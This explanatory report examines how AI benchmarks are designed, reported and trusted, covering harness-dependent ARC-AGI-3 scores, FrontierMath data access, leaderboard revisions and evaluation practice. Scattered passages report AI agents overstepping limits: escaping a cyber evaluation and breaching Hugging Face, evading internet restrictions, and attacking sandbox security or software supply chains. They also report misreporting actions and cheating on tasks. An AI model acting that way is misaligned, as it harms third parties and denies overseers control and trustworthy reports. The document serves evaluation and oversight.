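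In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, and OpenAI learned of it only a week later. The incident shows that real conditions can bring out behaviour that a company's tests did not lead it to expect. It doesn't prove that OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 wrongly, because an unreleased model also played a key role and Hugging Face may not have been as well protected as the targets in OpenAI's definition.

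Claude Opus 4.6 raised the opposite problem, because its scores were too high to rule much out. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had set cutoff scores on short research tasks, and could easily conclude that a model scoring below them had not reached this threshold. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the cutoffs, but this did not prove it could do the whole job, which requires months of planning and collaboration.

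Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer with existing or near-future tools, although some thought it might if the tools were powerful enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* confirms that the company's conclusion rested primarily on this survey because most of its autonomy tests were saturated. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the process behind it had broken down.

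The survey's one real strength was that the employees knew the job in question and used the model at work, which arguably makes their judgement more valid than a score on a short task. But they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and no outsider could repeat the survey. Surveying 160 employees instead of 16 would have made the result more precise without solving either problem.

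To assess the risk from biological weapons, Anthropic used a slower test in which experts worked with the model's help. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and still made errors serious enough to ruin the experts' protocols. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the next threshold, but said this was less clear than it would like. Trials with people can leave much uncertainty, as the laboratory trial with 153 novices did.

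In cybersecurity, the model solved nearly every Cybench problem with 30 attempts at each, and scored 66% on CyberGym with one attempt. Anthropic described all its cyber tests as saturated and said it could no longer use them to track progress. Its policy had no formal cyber threshold, so the high scores did not trigger a set response.

A company can also take precautions without determining what a model can do. Anthropic had committed to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that this safeguard would not depend on a difficult judgement about each model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, after the launch.

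Anthropic revised its overall policy the same month. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of a later system card, the new version puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on overall assessments of risk. This lets the company combine different kinds of evidence, but makes it harder for outsiders to predict what result would stop a release.

OpenAI took precautions with GPT-6 Astra before it had confirmed the danger. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand its safety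 testing.

"Cannot rule out" means only that the evidence for safety is too weak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company moved from a clean test to newer, more realistic ones to find out whether Astra was actually dangerous. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the score came from answers the model had already seen. So it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

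Experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

A set of 20 flaws gives only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. But OpenAI mainly needed to know whether Astra could carry out such attacks at all, and even one genuine success is strong evidence that it could. One part of OpenAI's definition also requires success against "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, so its conclusion depended partly on judgement.

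### An index that changed during launch week

Independent evaluators also have to make decisions around launches. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index on 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released Astra, and again on 7 September. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked ahead of Astra in the first revision, version 4.2, but the two models tied at 53 points in version 4.3.

The timing could make people suspect that Artificial Analysis had changed its tests because of the ranking they produced, or to help OpenAI. The company said it had planned version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable during earlier launches, but brought some of the changes forward because models were improving so quickly. It also said each change was justified on its own merits.

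The changes fit this explanation. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and raised the weight of private tests and hidden answers from 20% to 40% of the index. It also added AA-Briefcase, on which Fable 5.1 did better than Astra, and GDP.pdf, on which Astra led by 7 percentage points. Version 4.3 replaced two tests, one of them with a harder edition, and raised the weight of private tests and hidden answers to 45%.

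Version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. The test has a weight of 10%, so it gave Astra an advantage of 0.7 index points. But the 7.1-point gap on the test is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single model's score on its 66 tasks, so a different selection of tasks could easily have put Fable 5.1 ahead. The size of the overall change also depends on how the models did on the tests that Artificial Analysis removed.

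Even without bias, Artificial Analysis had discretion over a ranking too close for its tests to settle. Waiting to revise the index would also have affected the launch, since Astra would have appeared on a version the company considered out of date. Announcing revision dates in advance and publishing scores under both versions for a few weeks would give people less reason to suspect bias. For someone choosing between the two models, price may have mattered more than the tie, since the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1.

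### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

Developers sometimes hold back a model despite pressure to release it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have attracted plenty of attention.

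Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that internal tests found the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less reliable at reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train a model to work through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope.

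This is good evidence that an alignment test can stop a launch, but OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach. A few days earlier, it had paused some work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this agent used a different model. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so cancelling its successor didn't leave it without a new model.

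Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the evaluations. The public accounts also leave out the scores, the number of attempts and the standard the model had to meet. These details matter because some tests will show a decline by chance. If a company ran 20 independent safety tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have about a 26% chance of getting at least two false alarms. The specific behaviours OpenAI described make chance a less likely explanation, but outsiders can't calculate how unlikely it is.

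Results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra show why the choice of safety test matters. OpenAI tested whether models working on very hard cyber tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. Both results can be right, because a model may respect limits in some situations but not others.

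IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. Unless OpenAI identifies the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse, outsiders can't check whether the new model does better on them.

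## Which scores can be defended to non-specialists?

Most people who act on a score had no part in producing it. An executive may have to decide whether to launch a model, an official whether a rule applies to it, and a journalist whether to call it better than its rivals. They may never calculate a standard error, but any of them could have to defend their decision to someone who doubts the score. That person is likely to ask four questions.

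| Question | With a clean evaluation | With a robust evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the evaluator test? | Anyone can read the questions | Outsiders may have only a description and a few examples |
| Could someone else get the number? | Yes, if the evaluator publishes the settings | Only with access to the hidden items, or to similar experts and several weeks |
| Could the developer have prepared for it? | Yes, and nobody can easily show how much | Less easily, but it depends on who has seen the items |
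| What follows from it? | Usually something narrow | Something closer to real work if the tasks are realistic, but often with a wide margin of error |

The official needs a test that the company could not easily prepare for and, because the company may appeal against the decision, a score that another evaluator can reproduce. The journalist needs to know whether the rival models were given the same test under the same conditions. The executive can usually get those details from her own staff, but it is harder for her to find out whether the score predicts how the model will behave for customers.

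### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover. On the semi-private games, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differed in what information they kept available to Astra. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it shortens long histories by replacing older material with a summary (compaction).

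OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. Sol also used about a sixth as many output tokens. In the official harness, Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

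ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest effort setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The 99.9% is the best of six similar results, so "about 98%" would describe them better. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize gives no margin of error, so readers can't tell whether this difference was due to chance.

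Both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores measure how efficiently it played, not the share of games it won. They compare its number of actions with a human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which a reader could easily take to mean that an ordinary person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI is an interested party, but its estimate shows how misleading it would be to set "AI: 62.7%" beside "humans: 100%".

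OpenAI said in its launch post that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The post's table also listed scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness, which changed two settings "to better match real-world performance" and did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with features its own provider designed. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in capability but did not claim that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

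OpenAI has a reasonable case for its harness. Its two features, retained reasoning and compaction, are available to customers, and OpenAI uses them in its own products. ARC Prize originally barred custom harnesses because they can help on one game without helping on others. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That concern applies less to OpenAI's two features, which contain no strategy for any particular game and helped Astra across the whole semi-private set.

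The comparison in OpenAI's table is much harder to defend. Astra leads Opus 5 by 70 points there, but 37 of those points come from giving Astra a different harness. Opus 5 might have gained as much from a similar change. Strands Agents, which makes a rival harness, claims almost the same score for Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* as OpenAI reported for Astra. ARC Prize did not verify that result. In its announcement of verified scores, ARC Prize said it would recognise only results from its own tests on hidden tasks, partly because other claims confuse the market.

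The Standard harness gives every model the same interface, but it may disadvantage some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning probably loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. The 62.7% is still the right figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%, as long as the journalist explains that both models worked with limited memory.

The Provider Adapter score is more useful to an executive whose product will use OpenAI's memory features. An official needs a rule based on scores to specify the harness, because a rule that applied to any model scoring above 80% would cover Astra with one harness and exempt it with the other. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the higher score would usually be safer to use, since someone planning an attack would choose the better harness.

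Outsiders can check part of the result. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent* gives instructions for running the test software, but only ARC Prize can run the semi-private games. Money is another obstacle, because Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098. A fair report of both scores can still be short:

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games compared with people. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard software that every model gets, and it scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize does not treat these scores as proof of general intelligence.

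### How the press reported the launch

We know of no study of how lay readers interpret AI benchmark scores. Press coverage is the nearest substitute, but it shows how journalists interpreted the scores, not how their readers did.

The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses, a comparison it says "ran widely". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* reported that Astra had achieved perfect scores on three benchmarks, then gave one of those scores as 98%.

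Other writers included the caveat on the same day. The headline of Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reported both results. The blogger Willison gave both scores and what each had cost. These few articles can't show how common either kind of coverage was, but they show that the caveat isn't too technical for a news story.

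Journalists also had to deal with numbers that changed after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise.

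Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that OpenAI's system card for Astra did not give the number of items in its hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside the company can work out whether 4.2% and 2% differ by more than chance. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Until they do, anyone who quotes a launch score should keep a dated copy of the page.

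### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public, as a compromise between public and hidden benchmarks. The *content* is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining the results into a score. The *design* is a statement of what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

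They support this with economic models in which a person who doesn't know exactly how they will be judged has less reason to work towards the test. In one model, the judge announces that she will pick at random between two sets of scoring weights, so the person being judged has to spread his effort across everything she might reward. They also acknowledge models in which secrecy backfires. For instance, several developers could compare their scores to infer what a fixed hidden test contains.

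The table summarises their comparison of five tests. SEAL is a set of rankings by Scale AI, a company that also supplies training data to AI developers. HELM is a broad collection of language-model tests from Stanford.

| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admissions exam | Private, with supervised exam rooms | Public, including studies of how well scores predict college grades | Weaker protection than AI tests need |
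| NIST's face-recognition tests | Private, often even after the test | Mostly public, with published protocols and analyses of errors | Outsiders know little about the specific tasks |
| SEAL | Private | Partly public | Scale AI's training data may resemble its tests |
| Arena | New questions from users, with a public scoring formula | Mostly public | Large companies get more access and can test private variants |
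| HELM | Almost entirely public | Public, with 42 scenarios and 7 kinds of measurement | Developers can train on the questions |

Truong and colleagues' proposal is unclear about whether the scoring rule should be public. They count it as content, which they want to hide, but they also list "scoring methods" among the things to publish. An official would have to publish the rule, because a company can't reasonably accept a penalty when the pass mark is secret, and a court might not accept it either. The most workable version hides the questions and answers and publishes everything else, even though developers can then optimise for the formula.

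The comparison with the SAT is less reassuring than it looks, as Truong and colleagues recognise. A student leaves the exam partly remembering a few questions, but an evaluator testing a commercial model usually has to send the full text of every question to the developer's servers, and the developer may log it. A single run can expose the whole test, and the questions could end up in the training data of every later model.

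NIST avoids this problem because vendors submit their algorithms to it, so the test images can stay at NIST. An evaluator can likewise keep her questions private when testing an open-weight model by running it on her own computers. To test a closed model, she has to send the questions to its developer and rely on contracts, such as the no-retention agreements that the ARC Prize Foundation requires.

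ARC Prize's fully private tasks never reach those servers. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 of them, which ARC Prize uses for the final scoring of a competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls them "theoretically free from leakage". ARC Prize therefore doesn't test the best-known commercial models on its best-protected tasks.

The organisers of a discussion session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, go further than Truong and colleagues. They argue for tests that stay unpublished, run under controlled conditions and change continuously, which they say would make contamination "impossible by design". That claim is too strong if the questions still pass through developers' servers, and frequent changes probably protect such a test more than secrecy does.

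Supporters of full openness object that hidden parts of a test can conceal bias and favour whoever has privileged access. Outsiders can't check the answer key for errors or tell whether the questions happen to suit one company. They have to trust whoever keeps the test, and in early 2025 many people felt that Epoch AI had let them down.

### Who had seen FrontierMath?

The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not even to email the problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. In a new version of its paper, released at the same time, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support.

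A contractor who had worked on the benchmark then published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the online forum LessWrong, complaining that many contributors had not known about the funding and that OpenAI apparently had access to the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the comments. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the arrangement earlier. He confirmed that OpenAI had much of the dataset, but said there was "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the data.

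Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said OpenAI had staged its o3 presentation to look closer to AGI than it was. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

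Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI was still finalising that set, and OpenAI would receive its problems but not its solutions. Besiroglu had therefore overstated the restriction by describing the holdout as "unseen-by-OpenAI". Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part.

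No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that kept a promise not to train on them could still use them to compare many experimental models and keep the methods that scored best, as commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out. One contributor said that even a written promise would not reassure him much, because he didn't know how anyone would check it.

Epoch AI's later practice gives outsiders something they can check. When it tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, it listed exactly what OpenAI had access to and split the scores on that basis.

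| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If access had helped, GPT-5.4 Pro should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It did in Tiers 1–3 but did much worse on them in Tier 4, and Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 has a 95% margin of about 15 points, so the data are compatible with no benefit from access or with quite a large one. An earlier result from Epoch AI is also mildly reassuring, because five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

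Disclosure lets readers take OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath into account, though it doesn't make the benchmark fair to OpenAI's rivals. It doesn't have to be technical. For example, Our World in Data, a website that explains statistics to general readers, notes beside its FrontierMath chart that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

### Rewriting a weak claim

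SiliconANGLE's report of a "perfect" score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example of a claim that would not survive the four questions. A defensible version would be longer:

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the June 2026 version of FrontierMath Tier 4, equivalent to 40 of 41 private problems. The result is consistent with a success rate of 87% to almost 100% on similar problems. OpenAI ran the test itself and published the best result at any effort setting, without naming the harness. It also funded the benchmark and probably has access to at least half of these problems. The test checks final answers to very hard problems, so it doesn't show whether the model can write sound proofs or choose good research questions.

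The count of 41 comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which lists 43 problems, two of them public. The range is a 95% confidence interval calculated with an exact method, because the usual standard error formula works badly so close to 100%. The estimate of OpenAI's access comes from the old version, in which OpenAI had 28 of 48 problems. Epoch AI removed seven problems in the revision, so even if OpenAI had all seven, it would still have 21 of the remaining 41.

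A journalist might also want to write that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI lists Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, which is 36 of 41 problems. Even if Astra solved all 36 and four more, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. If Fable 5.1 scored 83%, as in the revision that TNW describes, Astra's lead would be six problems, and under the same assumption equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. The support for "beat" therefore depends on which version of OpenAI's table the journalist copied. "Solved 40 of 41 problems in a test that OpenAI funded" is safer, and short enough for a headline.

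## How should evaluators choose and combine them?

An evaluator should first identify the decision the result will inform, because a test that suits one decision can be useless for another. The table covers four common decisions.

| Decision | Suitable design | Main failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the new version become worse at anything (a regression)? | A large, fixed clean test, run on both versions with the same harness | The test doesn't cover what changed | Add some new items regularly and read a sample of answers |
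| Which model is better? | The same hidden or recent items for every model, under the same conditions | One developer has prepared more, or the harness suits one model better | Compare the gap between the models on old and new items, and with a second harness |
| Can we rule out a dangerous capability? | A quick, hard test first, then realistic tasks with many attempts and good tools | The model can do more than the testers got out of it | Raise the budget and improve the tools until the results stop rising |
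| Will a public claim hold up? | Hidden items with a published design, run by an outsider | The claim is broader than the test | Have a second evaluator repeat the test, and limit the claim to the tasks tested |

A saturated test can still catch regressions. Suppose the current version of a model passes 99% of 1,000 items and the next version passes 95%. The engineers have 40 more failures to read, far more than chance would produce. Evaluators can therefore drop a test from a ranking and keep using it for other purposes. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, from its Intelligence Index in June 2026 but kept running it on new models.

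Ruling out a dangerous capability takes many attempts. If a model fails a task n times in a row and the attempts are independent, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n. After 30 failures the limit is still nearly 10%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. The limit applies only to that task and the tools the model was given.

The decision also affects how strictly to standardise a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide to automated tests for outside evaluators. The guide advises them to grade every model's answers in the same way, but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out the most each model can do. It also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever software can score instead of what they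 set out to measure.

### When is the noisier test better?

Clean tests tend to have more bias and robust tests more chance error. An evaluator can compare them by combining the two:

total error = √(bias² + chance error²)

Bias is the average amount by which a score is too high or too low, and chance error is the standard error. Suppose a clean test has a chance error of 2 points and an upward bias that grows by 2 points with each generation of models, while a robust test has a chance error of 6 points and no bias.

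| Model generation | Inflation of the clean test | Total error of the clean test | Total error of the robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| First | 2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Third | 6 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8.2 | 6.0 |

The clean test is better until its inflation passes √(6² − 2²), or about 5.7 points, which happens in the third generation. Quadrupling its items would reduce its chance error to 1 point, but its total error in the third generation would still be 6.1 points, slightly more than the robust test's 6. Doubling the number of robust tasks would help much more, because it would cut that test's error to 4.2 points and make it the better test from the second generation.

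Inflation distorts rankings less than individual scores, because any inflation two models share cancels out when their scores are compared. If both clean scores are 6 points too high, the gap between them is unbiased. If the scores are independent, the chance error in the gap is 2.8 points on the clean test and 8.5 on the robust test. Even if only one model's score is inflated, the clean test measures the gap with less total error than the robust test as long as the inflation is below 8 points.

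The clean ranking may still be unfair. Uneven inflation of scores helps the same company every time, and repeating the test won't reveal it, whereas random error helps each company about equally often. For a public ranking, an evaluator may reasonably prefer the noisier test even where the clean one does better on the formula.

Evaluators rarely know the bias, and inflation measured in one model may not apply to the next. The assumption that the robust test has no bias is also optimistic, because hidden tasks can be faulty, judges can share a preference for long answers, and testers may fail to get a model's best work. But an evaluator can work out how large the bias would have to be to change her choice. In the example, that threshold is 5.7 points. The 2024 studies of GSM8K and TruthfulQA found gaps ranging from almost nothing to 16 points, so she couldn't assume that an old clean test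 was still the better one.

### Combining public, hidden and new items

Many evaluators publish a practice set and score models on a hidden set, which is one way to make a test's design public while keeping its content private. Developers can use the public items to fix problems with the harness, and outsiders can see what the tasks look like. For example, the software company Zapier publishes the code for AutomationBench, a test of tasks in business applications, and Artificial Analysis scores models on 657 private tasks held back from the public release.

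A practice set is also useful to evaluators, who may try several prompts and settings to get a model's best performance. If they try them on the same items they use for the final score, the score will be overfitted to those items. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

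On a small benchmark, that split makes the reported score much less precise. A fifth of GPQA Diamond is 40 questions, and at a score of 80% the standard error is 6.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the full set. The guide adds that the number of tuning items usually matters more than the percentage. An evaluator could therefore tune on 40 questions and report on the other 158, for a standard error of 3.2 points. If she has separate practice items, she can keep the whole scoring set for the final run.

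She can also check a large clean test with a small new one. Suppose a model scores about 80% on 1,000 old items and on 200 new items of the same kind and difficulty. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 3.1 points

so the 95% margin is about 6 points, and the check will often miss smaller inflation.

| True inflation | Chance that the check detects it |
|---|---|
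| 3 points | 16% |
| 6 points | 49% |
| 9 points | 83% |

Adding old items would barely help. Even an unlimited number would leave the margin at 5.5 points, whereas 1,000 new items would reduce it to 3.5.

The evaluator can't use the gap to correct the old score. If a model scores 84% on the old items and 78% on the new ones, subtracting the 6-point gap from 84% just gives 78%, with all the chance error of the small test. The new items are more useful for detecting inflation in the old scores. A large gap is a reason to stop quoting those scores and pay for more new items. If the gap is small, she can keep using the old test, but she should report that the check was likely to detect inflation only if it was about 9 points or more.

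### Rules to set in advance

When an evaluator changes a test after seeing the results, people may suspect that she did so because she disliked the ranking. Akhtar and colleagues therefore advise benchmark makers to decide at the design stage when they will revise, expand or retire a test. For example, they could drop a test from a ranking once the first- and fifth-placed models have stayed within two standard errors of each other for six months. The advice is sensible, but their study didn't compare benchmarks with and without such rules.

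Tests can also retire gradually. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, combines public scores from 452 benchmarks to help banks compare models. The weight of each benchmark is

discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is how widely the scores of the ten best recent models spread, coverage is the share of recent models that have a score, and recency is how new those models are. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. In Hudson's example, a benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, so it hardly counts even though it separates the best models well.

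This method leaves less room for favouritism because nobody has to decide when a test is finished. But the formula can give a contaminated test more weight if only some of the leading models have seen the questions, because their scores rise above the rest and discrimination increases. Hudson expects contaminated benchmarks to lose weight as the leaders' scores converge, which will happen if they have all seen the questions. The coverage factor also gives less weight to specialised tests that few models have taken, as Hudson acknowledges, and it would do the same to many hidden tests.

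When a test changes, the evaluator should run both versions on the same models for a while to show how the old scores relate to the new ones.

Even small corrections need a version number. The International Network suggests numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the first part changes with the design, the second with additions and the third with bug fixes. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for grading SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 seconds to 300 because correct but slow programs had been failing. It regraded the results as version 1.0.1. It has also had to replace grading models that their developers withdrew, so the record should identify the grader as well as the test.

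The main reason to limit submissions is that the worst-case error from reusing a test grows with the square root of the number of submissions. By that measure, a developer with 4 submissions a year can exploit luck a fifth as much as one with 100. The limit has to include private runs, and an evaluator can enforce it only if she controls the test items. Years of repeated use seem to have done little harm to ImageNet, so the limit probably matters most for small tests that developers badly want to win.

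The plan should also list which tests the evaluator will repeat on the final version of the model. Otherwise, readers may mistake a slow test's result on an earlier snapshot for a result on the final model. If the developer used the evaluator's scores to choose among several variants, the winner needs a test on new items, since its lead is partly luck. The International Network's guide recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model. This makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards, though the guide offers no evidence of how much it improves AI evaluations.

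### What to check and keep from each run

Reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, is one of the best-supported of these practices. Anthropic lowered published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 because of newly found cheating, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

Long tasks produce more text than people can read, so evaluators also use software to look for cheating. In its procedure for FrontierCode 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives a score of zero to any attempt that its scanner flags. This could give honest attempts a zero too. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 attempts, and a scanner catches 18 of them but also flags 3% of the honest attempts. It would flag about 47 attempts, about 29 of them honest. Evaluators should check a scanner against human judgements on a sample, as the International Network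 advises, and preferably read the flagged attempts before changing any scores.

When evaluators publish their settings, others can find out why two scores differ. The settings should include the company that ran the model, because some providers run the same model with less numerical precision or a lower limit on input length. The guide suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores to catch a badly configured model. This is a good way to find faults, but an evaluator who keeps adjusting the settings until her scores match the developer's is no longer providing an independent check.

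Some faults come to light only months later. A commentary in SC Media argues that buyers of cyber evaluations should get a dated record of each run, which would list:

- the version of the harness or test environment
- the network access that the model had
- the targets it was allowed to attack
- the settings of the model and its safeguards
- whether the run shared its environment with other customers' tests
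- a reference to the stored evidence.

If the evaluator later finds a fault, she can use these records to work out which past runs it affected. The commentary recommends that contracts give buyers the right to ask for this.

In summer 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. A review on that scale would be impossible without stored records. Records make it possible to find and correct mistakes, though they don't make the original result more accurate.

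The International Network does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. Saving the settings and logs is a good start, because it is cheap and nobody can do it afterwards. Reading a sample of transcripts should probably come next, since it has changed published results.

### NIST's draft guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to turn practices like these into official guidance. On 30 January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI, and the practices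 are voluntary. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026) mentions two specific measures in the draft. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that evaluators place in a test's files. If a model can reproduce it, the model has probably trained on those files, though the string won't reveal that a model has seen reworded questions. The draft also covers fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output, so that no model wins simply by using more computing power. That suits a ranking, but in a safety test a tight budget could hide a dangerous capability.

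The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version as of December 2026. The International Network's guide, which builds on the draft, still linked to the public-comment version in July. Evaluators can use the draft, but they shouldn't present it as a finished NIST standard.

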